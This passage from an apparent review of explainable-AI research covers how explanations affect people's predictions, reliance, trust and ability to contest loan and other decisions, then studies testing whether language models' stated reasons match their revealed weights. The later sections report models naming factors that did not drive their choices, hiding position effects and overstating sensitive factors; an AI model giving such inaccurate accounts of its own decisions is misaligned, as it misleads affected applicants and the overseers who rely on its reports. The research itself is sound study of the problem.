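Studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people who reasoned with feature attributions predicted the AI correctly about 49 percent of the time on mushroom data and about 76 percent on wine-quality data. A difference that large between datasets can easily hide a gain of a few points from an explanation, and it makes single studies easy to misread. Silva and colleagues cite *Evaluating Explainable AI* as evidence that feature importance improved understanding, while *Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites it as evidence that explanations failed to improve simulation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* ran 39 separate tests, each pairing one method with one kind of data, so it could offer some support for both claims.

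The number of examples matters most for counterfactuals. If Ana learns only that a debt of 15 would have been enough, she still doesn't know how her lender treats income. A second and third counterfactual would fill in some gaps. Kölmel and colleagues describe an earlier loan-application experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who could explore several counterfactuals understood the system better than those who saw one. Participants in the study by Xuan and colleagues saw one counterfactual for each model, while those in the drink-driving experiment saw 40. This difference may explain why counterfactuals looked weak in the first study and modestly helpful in the second.

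The choice of control group can also create an apparent benefit. A counterfactual gives people an extra example, since it shows an altered case and the system's decision on it. In the drink-driving experiment, the control group learned the app's decisions on 40 people during training. The counterfactual group learned those decisions plus the decisions on 40 altered versions of the same people, each just across the legal limit. Examples near a threshold are especially informative, so the additional cases might explain the counterfactual group's whole advantage. Researchers could test this by showing the control group the altered cases as ordinary examples.

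Kölmel and colleagues make a related criticism of research on interactive explanations. People who can adjust an explanation often also learn more facts about the model than people who see a fixed one, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effect of control from the effect of information. When the researchers gave all groups equivalent information, people who could adjust the explanation showed no advantage in understanding.

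Studies can also disagree because the effect is small. Warren and colleagues had about 40 people in each group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. If an explanation's true benefit is only a couple more correct answers in 40, studies of this size will sometimes find it and sometimes miss it, even if they are all run correctly.

Haag (2025) pooled experiments on classification tasks in a meta-analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, and found that people did better with support from an AI that explained itself. However, the explanations were not the main reason for the improvement, and the type of explanation seemed to make little difference. The measured effect of explanations also varied with the studies' risk of bias. These results measure task performance, which people can improve by copying good advice, so they provide little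 evidence about whether people could predict the AI.

### Evidence on bare factor lists

None of the five main experiments gave one group a list of several factors and nothing else. The nearest conditions differ from such a list in various ways:

| Study | Nearest condition | Difference from a bare list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | Unsigned importance chart | Adds a ranking and the size of each bar | 68% understood what it contained, but few noticed that direction was missing |
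| Warren and colleagues | Causal sentence | Names one factor and gives the person's value | 61.4% correct predictions, not significantly above the control group's 59.0% |
| Silva and colleagues | Sentence naming the most relevant feature | Names one factor | No significant difference in accuracy on a task that didn't involve predicting the agent |

A bare list of Ana's three factors would give less information about each factor than the importance chart or the causal sentence, so it would probably do little to help people predict the system, though the evidence for this is indirect. Readers would at least learn from the list that debt isn't the only factor, which they wouldn't learn from a sentence about debt alone.

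A direct test would be fairly easy to run with a lender like Ana's. Researchers could show every participant the same refused applicants and the same altered cases. One group would get no explanation, another would get the bare list of factors, and a third would get the list showing which factors belong together, such as "debt, or income and missed payment together" for Ben. All participants would then predict what the lender would do if an applicant won a dispute over a missed payment.

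## Do explanations help people decide, contest and act?

Few people want to predict a lender's decisions for their own sake. A loan officer who sees a recommendation to refuse Ana has to decide whether to follow it. Ana has to decide whether to dispute the refusal, change something and reapply, or try another lender. Researchers who study explanations in use measure several different outcomes:

- **Reported trust:** how far people say they trust the system, usually in a questionnaire.
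- **Reliance:** how often, or how closely, people follow the system's output.
- **Decision quality:** how often the person and the system together get the right answer.
- **Ability to contest or act:** whether an affected person can get a wrong decision corrected or a later application approved.

An explanation can improve one of these and make another worse, so a study that measures only trust reveals little about the rest.

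### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they follow it although it is wrong, and under-rely when they reject it although it is right. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 recommendations from an AI. The table shows how many decisions she would get right with different explanations, using invented figures:

| | Correct advice she follows | Wrong advice she follows | Right decisions if the AI is right 80 times | Right decisions if the AI is right 60 times |
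|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 74 | 68 |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 90% | 78 | 61 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 95% | 30% | 90 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation makes her rely more on the AI in both cases, which helps when the AI is better than she is and hurts when it is worse. Even with the better AI, she gets 78 decisions right, while the AI would have got 80 right without her. Her review is useful only if she can tell good advice from bad, so more trust alone is not a benefit.

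Explanations often persuade people without helping them decide better. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested two types of explanation for software that advises people on managing diabetes. One type stated the rule behind the advice, and the other described a similar past situation. Both persuaded participants to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than the advice alone. Stating the rule did, however, help participants identify the factor that had decided the case.

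DHInsights, a digital-health news site, reports a similar pattern among laypeople who made diagnoses with the help of an AI. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer alone reduced their accuracy by 14.6 percent, and seeing the answer with an explanation written by a language model reduced it by 21.1 percent. When the AI was right, the explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than the answer alone did.

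### When trust and reliance move apart

The experiment in *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance* (2023) measured both outcomes. Its 380 participants imagined subletting six apartments. For each one they estimated a price, saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI, and settled on a final price. Some got no explanation, some read which features had mattered most, and some read a counterfactual as well. The measure of reliance was how far people moved towards the recommendation:

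**weight of advice = (final price − first price) / (recommended price − first price)**

Someone who started at $1,000, saw a recommendation of $830 and settled on $915 would score 0.5.

On average, people moved about 70 percent of the way to the AI's recommended price. Explanations made no significant difference across all six apartments. When the researchers then analysed only the three apartments for which the AI had recommended a lower price, the counterfactual group scored 0.78, significantly more than the 0.69 scored by the group without explanations. The feature-importance group scored 0.73, which was not significantly different from either. For recommendations to raise the price, all three groups scored between 0.67 and 0.69. The researchers suggest that people feared ending up with no tenant if they asked for more, and that explanations couldn't overcome this fear.

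Reported trust didn't follow the same pattern. The groups' trust scores did not differ significantly, and the group without explanations had the highest average.

Greater reliance was no improvement in this experiment, because the software made its recommendations by randomly moving each participant's own estimate up or down by 10 to 20 percent. The counterfactuals led people to follow advice that had no basis. This effect is uncertain, because it appeared only after the researchers split the data.

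In a game about mushrooms, showing people feature importance raised their reported trust but also made them more selective about which AI they followed. De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, recruited 215 people to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, and analysed data from 211. Each person played one round with an AI that was 96 percent accurate and one with an AI that was 60 percent accurate, and learned after every mushroom whether they had chosen well.

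| | No explanation | Counterfactual | Feature importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (0 to 7) | 4.50 | 4.60 | 4.98 |
| Followed the accurate AI | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| Followed the inaccurate AI | 84% | 81% | 75% |

In a study by De Brito Duarte and colleagues, feature importance raised questionnaire ratings of trust in both AIs, including the inaccurate one. But the group shown feature importance followed the inaccurate AI's advice less often than the other groups did. People without explanations followed both AIs equally often. The researchers warn that explanations seem to cause over-reliance when a system performs badly, which fits the questionnaire results but not what people did.

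This is some of the best evidence that feature importance can help people judge advice, but the compliance figures don't show whether people rejected the right recommendations. Even the inaccurate AI was right more often than wrong, so rejecting its advice at random would have lowered a player's score. De Brito Duarte and colleagues also think the charts conveyed how uncertain the AI was. If that is why they helped, rather than the factors they showed, a simple confidence figure might have worked just as well.

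*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a link between users' reported trust and their over-reliance, and uses reported trust to decide which explanation to show. When users reported trust of at least 8 out of 10, the system showed them reasons against its own answer. This reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in almost all settings. For users with low trust, explanations that supported the answer reduced under-reliance. A bank could copy this by showing a loan officer who reports high trust in the system the best case for approving Ana before the officer confirms the refusal.

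### Therapists and wrong advice

Counterfactuals looked better in an experiment where the AI was usually wrong. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to watch videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and assess the quality of the movement. Participants first judged each video on their own, then saw the AI's assessment with an explanation and gave a final answer.

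In one condition, participants saw a chart of the three most important features. In the other, they also saw text describing feature changes that would have altered the AI's assessment. The experiment therefore tested adding counterfactuals to feature importance, not replacing one with the other. Each participant assessed eight cases in each condition, and the researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong in five of them.

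After seeing a wrong assessment, people did worse than they had done alone. With the chart only, therapists' scores fell by 8.6 points and laypeople's by 18. With counterfactuals added, the scores fell by 2.8 and 14 points. Counterfactuals also changed how often people followed the AI:

| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assessments followed | 11 fewer out of 35 | 28 fewer out of 50 |
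| Correct assessments followed | 6 fewer out of 21 | 4 fewer out of 30 |

Participants followed 39 fewer wrong assessments but also ten fewer correct ones, a net gain of 29 right decisions out of 136. Lee and Chew summarise this as a 21 percent reduction in over-reliance, although the figure measures that net gain.

The distinction matters because the AI was wrong far more often than a usable system would be. Adding counterfactuals made people reject about 46 percent more of the wrong assessments, but also about 20 percent more of the correct ones. If these rates held elsewhere, counterfactuals would do more harm than good whenever the AI was wrong less than about 30 percent of the time. The model scored 0.93 and 0.79 out of 1 in ordinary tests on the two aspects of movement it assessed, so its error rate would probably be below 30 percent.

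The results on trust need the same caution. Participants rated their trust at 74 out of 100 with the chart alone and 45 with counterfactuals added. The lower rating was more realistic because the AI was right in only 37.5 percent of cases, but it would have been much too low for the model's normal performance. Counterfactuals may have made people more sceptical in general, or just slower, since they spent 75 seconds on each case instead of 57.

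The results are also uncertain because the study had only 17 participants. With counterfactuals, laypeople followed 28 fewer wrong assessments out of 50, but their scores fell only four points less than with the chart alone, possibly because they had already judged the videos in the counterfactual condition better before they saw the AI's assessment.

### What people prefer to receive

An applicant usually has no recommendation to follow or reject, because the lender has already decided. Several studies therefore record which explanations people say they would want.

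*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) used conjoint analysis, a market research method. Respondents repeatedly chose between two explanations, one a counterfactual and the other a ranking of factors by importance. The explanations also differed in length and specificity, so the researchers could estimate how much each property affected respondents' choices.

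In the first study, 216 people showed no clear preference between rankings and counterfactuals for explaining refused loans. The second study had 960 people and covered both approvals and refusals. Respondents again showed no significant preference when the loan was refused, but they preferred rankings when it was approved. This makes sense, because a counterfactual about an approved loan tells the customer how she could have been refused, which few people want to know.

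Respondents generally preferred six factors to three, but showed no clear preference when a small loan was refused. Customers may therefore want more reasons than the four that the CFPB advises as a maximum. But people who prefer a longer list might not remember it or act on it. Respondents also preferred specific features in explanations of loan decisions, but broad categories such as "sports websites" for online adverts.

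Respondents in these studies judged which explanation a person in a short story would prefer. They had not been refused anything themselves, and someone who had been refused might care more about what to do next.

*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to a bare factor list. The simplest explanations had the form "Because X, the prediction is P", where X was one to three features. Others were counterfactuals or more complicated "even if" statements, the latter describing changes that would have left the prediction the same. Each of the 280 participants rated eight explanations of one type, all from a credit-risk model.

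Participants rated the simple explanations as understandable about 70 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for counterfactuals. They rated the level of detail as sufficient only about 40 percent of the time for either type. The number of features affected ratings of detail more than the type of explanation did. Across all types, participants were satisfied with the detail in about 35 percent of ratings when an explanation named one feature, 50 percent with two and 60 percent with three. They also found longer simple explanations more understandable.

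This is evidence against letters that name a single reason. It is much weaker evidence on whether a list helps, because participants only rated the explanations and did not use them. The model's predictions were right about two thirds of the time, so an explanation could be rated highly even when the prediction it described was wrong.

### Choosing and checking a remedy

When a lender offers several routes to approval, applicants disagree about which is easiest. In the first study of loan remedies by Choudhury and colleagues, the researchers' estimates of effort predicted participants' choices poorly. One participant thought education would be the hardest feature to change, while another chose credit score.

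Their second study, with 41 people, therefore estimated how hard each person found each kind of change. In a first interview, participants imagined 25 loan refusals and chose between two remedies for each. The researchers based their estimates on these choices. In a second interview, participants compared a remedy selected using their personal estimates with the one nearest to the original application. They chose the personalised remedy 80 percent of the time.

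People also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. Interviewers found these limits by gradually making each participant's preferred remedy more demanding until the participant rejected it. One participant ruled out raising a credit score above 780 because that would take years of on-time payments. Another couldn't increase their income by more than 20 percent without changing jobs. Participants didn't mind whether figures were rounded and were as happy with an income target of $5,257.29 as with $5,500.

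The model that Choudhury and colleagues built from personal effort and limits was 84 percent accurate, but on only 32 choices. They built it from the same data, so it may do worse with new people. Before suggesting a target, a lender could ask Ana how much debt she could repay. That would be more reliable than guessing from other customers' data, whatever the model's exact accuracy.

Once Ana has chosen a remedy, she needs to know whether her plan will work. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested this with 252 people who played refused loan applicants. Half saw counterfactuals with exact values, and the others saw ranges. All of them answered 12 questions of three kinds:

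- which change would be most likely to get an application approved
- whether the lender would approve a particular altered application
- which feature of an approved application, if it changed slightly, would be most likely to cause a refusal

People shown ranges answered 9.2 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people shown exact values. Those shown ranges also felt they understood the system better and were more satisfied. The explanation's format (table, text or drawing) had no clear effect on the number of correct answers.

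This benefit is much larger than in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, where ranges did not significantly outperform single points. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. VanNostrand and colleagues let people consult the explanation while they answered, and a range often contained the answer. If the lender tells Ana that it will approve any income from 38 to 42 with any debt from 10 to 14, she can see that an income of 39 and a debt of 13 would pass. If it tells her only that a debt of 15 would have been enough at her current income of 40, she has to guess whether that combination would pass. Many people given exact values guessed that the lender would approve anything close to them.

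The experiment shows that people can use ranges to check a plan, but not that they would carry it out or that the lender's model would still be the same by the time they did.

### Perceived fairness

Explanations can make a decision seem fairer. VanNostrand and colleagues summarise experiments by Schoeffer and colleagues and by Yurrita and colleagues in which people gave the highest fairness ratings when they received feature importance and counterfactuals together. They also describe work by Binns and colleagues in which counterfactuals made decisions seem more just than other explanations did. In that work, however, the situation participants read about mattered more than the explanation.

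Higher fairness ratings don't show that a decision was fair. Suppose a lender takes five points off the score of every applicant from one part of town and explains its refusals politely and in detail. Applicants may well rate it as fairer than a lender that treats everyone equally and explains nothing. A refused applicant who accepts an unfair decision because of its explanation is worse off than one who gets angry and complains. Presentation alone can also affect ratings. In an experiment by van Berkel and colleagues, cited by VanNostrand and colleagues, text summaries of data led to higher fairness ratings than scatterplots.

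People may also want conflicting things from a fair process. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues studied explanations together with human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. Participants' comments showed a tension between considering personal circumstances and treating everyone consistently. If an officer overlooks Ana's missed payment because she was in hospital, Ana will probably think that fair, but Ben, whose missed payment counted in full, may not. Participants also wanted human involvement but quick decisions, and enough information to understand the process without being overwhelmed. A better explanation can't resolve these tensions, because they concern how the lender should decide.

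### Successful challenges and later approvals

To contest a decision, a person first has to notice that something is wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, built an experiment around this step. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) asked consumers to judge credit decisions made with the help of AI, and compared three groups with different explanations against a control group. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) lists the errors that participants had to recognise, along with a decision that was correct:

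- **Wrong data:** the prediction was wrong because of an error in the data that went into it.
- **Over-reliance on one feature:** the algorithm gave too much weight to a single piece of information.
- **A missing feature:** the algorithm ignored something relevant.

Different explanations should help Ana find different problems with the decision. She can spot wrong data if the lender shows her the values it used. She could find a missing feature from a complete factor list, but not from a list of the top four reasons. She would need some measure of a feature's weight to see that the algorithm relied on it too heavily.

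To correct an error she has noticed, Ana still has to find out whom to contact, send evidence, wait for a reply and persuade the lender to look again. None of the experiments described here followed a real applicant from an explanation to a successful challenge or a later approval.

In the European court cases, people won mostly because explanations were missing or misleading. The cases show that people can enforce a right to an explanation, but not that receiving one leads to a loan.

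The closest evidence on later approvals comes from simulated reapplications. Feature attributions did not help participants more than short lists of reasons like those on an American denial notice. Showing participants several counterfactuals led to more successful reapplications, but they ended up worse off than with the lists when circumstances unknown to the lender had large effects. For example, if Ana learned from a letter that an income of 60 would be enough, she might take a better-paid job without considering that she would have to borrow for a car. A list that named only her income and debt might have led her to consider both.

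Lenders could test this on real applicants at little cost, since they already send letters to the people they refuse. They could randomly vary the explanation in the letter and record how many recipients dispute their data, win the dispute, reapply and get approved. They should also record who repays, because an explanation that helps people get loans they can't afford would harm them.

### Laypeople, invented stakes and simple models

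These experiments may not apply to real lending, because most of them recruited members of the public online, gave them invented decisions with little at stake, and explained models with only a few features.

Using laypeople as participants is a serious weakness in research on loan officers, but much less so in research on applicants, who are mostly laypeople themselves. In Lee and Chew's experiment, wrong advice lowered therapists' scores less than laypeople's, so experience seems to give some protection. But the therapists were still misled, despite having almost 13 years of experience on average. King's College London describes a more realistic design, in which medical professionals accept or reject prescriptions in a copy of the software they normally use. It warns that explanations can create a risk of over-reliance in that setting too.

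Invented stakes could bias the results in either direction. In a riskier version of the mushroom game, eating a second poisonous mushroom ended the game. Players then reported less trust in the inaccurate AI, but they followed its advice just as often. But losing a game matters far less than losing a home, and people with a mortgage at risk might study an explanation for hours.

The volunteers also judged invented files, so they couldn't notice, as a real applicant might, that a missed payment belonged to someone else. Exposing wrong data is one of the best uses of a factor list, so experiments with invented applicants probably understate how much lists help people contest decisions.

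On the other hand, researchers exclude people who don't pay attention. In the apartment experiment, they removed more than half of the 798 people who finished the survey, mostly for failing simple questions about the task. A lender can't remove the customers who only skim its letters, so explanations may help real customers less than they helped the remaining participants.

Testing explanations on simple models probably makes them seem more useful than they would be in practice. The loan model had four features in the experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues and five in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. Someone can check a plan against four ranges in a minute. With thirty features, a lender would have to leave out most of the ranges, and the applicant could no longer tell whether her plan met all of them.

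## Language models that state their own reasons

Suppose Ana's lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads her file, refuses the loan and writes the letter explaining why. The letter might give her debt and her missed payment as the reasons, or tell her that she would have got the loan with a debt of 15. The lender wouldn't need separate software to explain the decision, and Ana could ask follow-up questions. But anyone could check a letter about the formula's decision against the arithmetic, while this letter is just more text from the model that made the decision. Language models learn from huge numbers of human explanations, so they can write a plausible one whether or not it matches what drove the decision.

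Researchers test such letters by comparing stated factors, which the model names as reasons, with revealed weights, which are estimates of how much each factor influences the model's actual choices. Revealed weights describe a pattern across many decisions, unlike token-level attribution, which scores the words in a single prompt.

### How researchers measure revealed weights

1. Write many case descriptions in which the attributes vary independently of one another.
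2. Ask the model to decide each case in a new conversation, so that it can't see its earlier answers.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the decisions from the attributes. Its coefficients are the revealed weights.
4. Ask the model which factors mattered, and compare its answers with the weights.

For example, researchers might send the lender's model 1,000 invented files. Half, picked at random, have a debt of 10 and the rest a debt of 20. Half of each group also have a missed payment. The model approves 70 percent of the files with the lower debt and 45 percent of those with the higher debt, a difference of 25 points. It approves 62 percent of the files without a missed payment and 53 percent of those with one, a difference of nine points. The model's letters are misleading if they usually name the missed payment as the main reason.

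For yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually fit a logistic regression:

**log odds of approval = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …**

Here each x is an attribute and each β is its weight. The attributes need to vary independently because real applicants with high debts may also have more missed payments, making it hard to tell which of the two the model responds to. Invented files solve this problem, although some describe unusual people. A revealed weight is an average, so it can hide an interaction like the one between debt and missed payments in the lender's old formula.

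The method comes from research on human judges. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, trace it to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats a judgement as a weighted sum of visible cues. Smith and colleagues used the model in 2003 and found that practitioners prescribing for depression weighted the cues differently from the treatment guidelines. People also misreport their own weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, put the highest correlation yet found between people's reported and actual weights at about 0.80. Poor measurement may explain some of the apparent gap. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people say they value in AI responses with the responses they rate highly. The two were almost unrelated when the researchers measured each quality by features of the text, but positively related when they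 used other participants' perceptions of it.

### Reporting randomly assigned preferences

A model could correctly report that it prefers condos with high ceilings by relying on what most people prefer, without any knowledge of its own choices. Plunkett and colleagues ruled this out by giving models random preferences.

They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character chose whichever option had the higher total

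**Σ ωᵢoᵢ**

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on it, converted to a common scale. If Macbeth's weights happened to be −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, he would tend to choose small condos with high ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights.

They then estimated the weights the models had learned from 50 new choices per character. These closely matched the assigned ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers told the models to make further choices as each character but to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table shows how closely the reports correlated with the weights behind the models' choices:

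| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, reports by the model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is a control. The original models had never seen the characters' choices, and their guesses were almost useless, so common sense can't explain the accuracy in the second row. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

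For the third row, the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The last two rows show whether this training generalises. For these rows, the models made choices on behalf of 100 new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean. The models had learned no special preferences for these characters.

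A lender would be most interested in the last row, because nobody will have given its model random preferences. But that result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's choices for Jean Valjean reflect what it believes he would like, and it could report that belief fairly accurately from common sense alone. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to use the scale from −100 to 100.

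Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, because training a model to make certain choices may also have taught it to report the matching weights. Ana would care more about whether the reports are accurate. At a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, and at 0.75 they account for about 56 percent. Trained models came close to the best human result, but a letter from an untrained model could easily put Ana's factors in the wrong order.

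### Naming the most important factor

A denial letter is more likely to name a main reason than to give five numbers. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested such statements from language models. They asked the models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, rated low, medium or high. Every choice involved a trade-off between attributes.

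The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without written reasoning. For each model, setting and theme, they fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 answers and tested it on 1,200 answers to new problems. The regression multiplies each attribute's weight by the difference between the options, counting one step from low to medium or from medium to high as 1. With invented weights, a choice between drugs A and B might look like this:

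| Attribute | Weight | A's advantage over B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Safety | 1.0 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Adherence | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Durability | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **1.0** |

The total is positive, so the regression predicts that the model will choose A. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so it is the inferred driver. If the model chooses A but gives adherence as its reason, the stated reason doesn't match the inferred driver. If efficacy were removed from both descriptions, the total would be −0.2 and the predicted choice would change to B. If adherence were removed instead, the total would be 0.2 and the prediction would still be A.

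Across all themes and models, the regressions predicted 80.4 percent of the new choices. The attribute the language model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0 percent of the time. Asking the model to score all four attributes in a separate conversation gave a similar match rate of 61.3 percent.

When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3 percent of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random. Many of the mismatches also occurred where the two largest contributions were nearly equal. In those cases, the stated factor differed from the driver 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent where one contribution was clearly larger.

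Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases in which the stated factor and the inferred driver differed, and removed one or the other from the prompt. Removing the inferred driver changed the model's choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the stated factor. When they instead set the attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6 and 30.6 percent.

### The fitted model is also an approximation

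A defender of the language models could object that the inferred driver isn't the true reason either, since the regression assumes that the effects of the attributes add up, and it mispredicts about a fifth of the choices.

The regression's errors probably make the stated factors look worse than they are. In the main comparison, Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favours the option the regression predicted, even if the language model chose the other one. When the prediction was wrong, a sensible stated factor could hardly match the driver, because it would favour the option the model chose. If no stated factor matched in those cases, the match rate in the remaining cases would be about 76 percent, compared with 61 percent overall.

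The gap still appeared in a further test with six attributes of hospitals, where the researchers defined the driver by the option the language model had actually chosen. GPT-5-mini's stated factor matched the driver 64 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B's 56 percent.

The removal test is the best answer to the objection because it changes the prompt and shows how the language model's choice responds. The models' choices agreed only 73 percent of the time across repeated and reordered versions of the same problem, so some would have changed even with nothing removed. This makes each percentage hard to interpret alone, but it affects both, so the difference between them is more informative. The stated factor often did matter, but the regression was better at finding an attribute that could change the choice.

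How well a regression describes a language model depends on the task. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found in a hiring experiment that a weighted sum explained 90 percent of the variation in a model's scores. A more flexible method that allows for interactions explained 93 percent.

### An unstated factor in hotel recommendations

A model's stated reasons may also omit a factor because nobody would accept it as a reason. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve language models to recommend one of five invented hotels and explain why. They varied the hotels' attributes and their order at random, with 3,024 choices per model in the main experiment. On average, the attributes changed a hotel's chance of being the model's choice as follows:

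| Attribute | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| Large number of reviews | +8.3 |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 (no detectable effect) |

The models' stated reasons ranked the attributes in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 depending on the model. But the models cited brand more often than its tiny effect justified, and they used the number of reviews without mentioning it.

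The models also favoured the hotel at the top of the list but hardly ever gave its position as a reason. Being first was worth about $12 a night on average, and far more for one model. If a lender's model compared applicants in batches, Ana's place in the batch could affect her result in the same way. A list of sensible reasons would not reveal this, but the lender could detect it by shuffling the files and running the model again.

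### Weights in hiring, credit and grading

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how much weight Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to different criteria when it scored freelance software developers for jobs in France. They combined 10,800 invented profiles with 16 job descriptions and had the model score each of the 172,800 pairs out of ten. Having too little experience lowered a candidate's score by up to 2.25 points, having no track record on the freelancing platform by 1.2, and having the wrong technical skills by 0.7. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by only 0.06, and names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made no significant difference on average.

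The weights also showed that candidates lost points for a daily rate below the client's budget as well as above it, which recruiters might not expect. In some of its explanations, the model treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience. A rejected freelancer who saw only "daily rate" on a list of factors would probably lower their rate, which could make their next score worse.

An auditor who looked only at the average effect of a name would miss differences between groups. When everything else matched the job, candidates with Arab names scored slightly lower, but they lost fewer points for inexperience. The researchers didn't systematically compare the weights with the model's explanations, so the study shows what affected the scores, but not how accurately the model explained them.

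Weller and Barkett studied credit decisions with the same German dataset that several tests of attribution and counterfactuals used. They gave five language models 1,000 past applications and compared each model's weights with those of the bank's historical decisions. To compare two sets of weights, they used cosine similarity:

**cos θ = (β_bank · β_model) / (‖β_bank‖ ‖β_model‖)**

The score is 1 when the weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they tend to point in opposite directions. The five models scored between −0.25 and 0.06. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of a balanced set of applications and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent, yet each matched the historical outcomes about half the time. An applicant's chances therefore depended heavily on which model the lender used, and accuracy figures wouldn't have shown this.

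The models also labelled how important each factor was. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the applicant's status as a foreign worker "high" in 56.8 percent of cases. That factor's share of the weights in its decisions was 0.15, and fell to 0.03 after the researchers described the bank's own weighting. The comparison is rough, because a label of "high" doesn't correspond to any particular share. But it suggests that a model can overstate its use of a sensitive factor as well as hide it. If the model overstates it, an applicant might complain of discrimination that had little to do with the refusal.

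The closest evidence on grading comes from models that judge other models' answers, not students' work. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges whose verdicts depended strongly on the order of the answers.

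When comparing two home-workout plans, all 19 remaining judges found the second more specific, and all 18 who judged insight consistently found the first more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 on which was better. A list of the qualities they considered wouldn't explain the split. Regression weights come closer to explaining it. Each judge's weights were very similar when estimated from different halves of the data, while the average correlation between different judges was only 0.61.

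Cao and colleagues also kept each judge's attribute ratings and fitted new weights to the preferred answers in the data. This raised agreement with those preferences on new pairs from 66.5 to 72.0 percent on average. A school could similarly set the weights of a marking scheme itself and publish them, so that students could check the rule that produced the final mark. The ratings would still come from the model.

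### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A language model can also answer Ana's question about what would have changed the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such answers from seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease.

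Each task had only two to four features, and the researchers collected the model's prediction for every possible combination of values. They therefore knew exactly which changes would reverse a prediction. They checked two properties:

- **Validity:** given the altered case in a new conversation, the model changes its prediction.
- **Minimality:** the change is no larger than necessary.

For minimality, they measured how far a valid counterfactual overshot the nearest case that would have worked:

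**excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z\*)**

Here z is the original case, z′ is the model's counterfactual, z\* is the nearest case with the opposite prediction, and d is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1.

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models almost always gave a valid one, but the change was usually much larger than necessary. o3's counterfactuals were all valid, but they overshot by an average of 16 percent of the full range on incomes, 42 percent on houses and 50 percent on heart disease. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, o3 suggested the largest possible house 46 percent of the time.

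When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually made the change too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97 to 36 percent. The valid answers were now close to the threshold, but no model found the exact minimum more than 32 percent of the time on any task.

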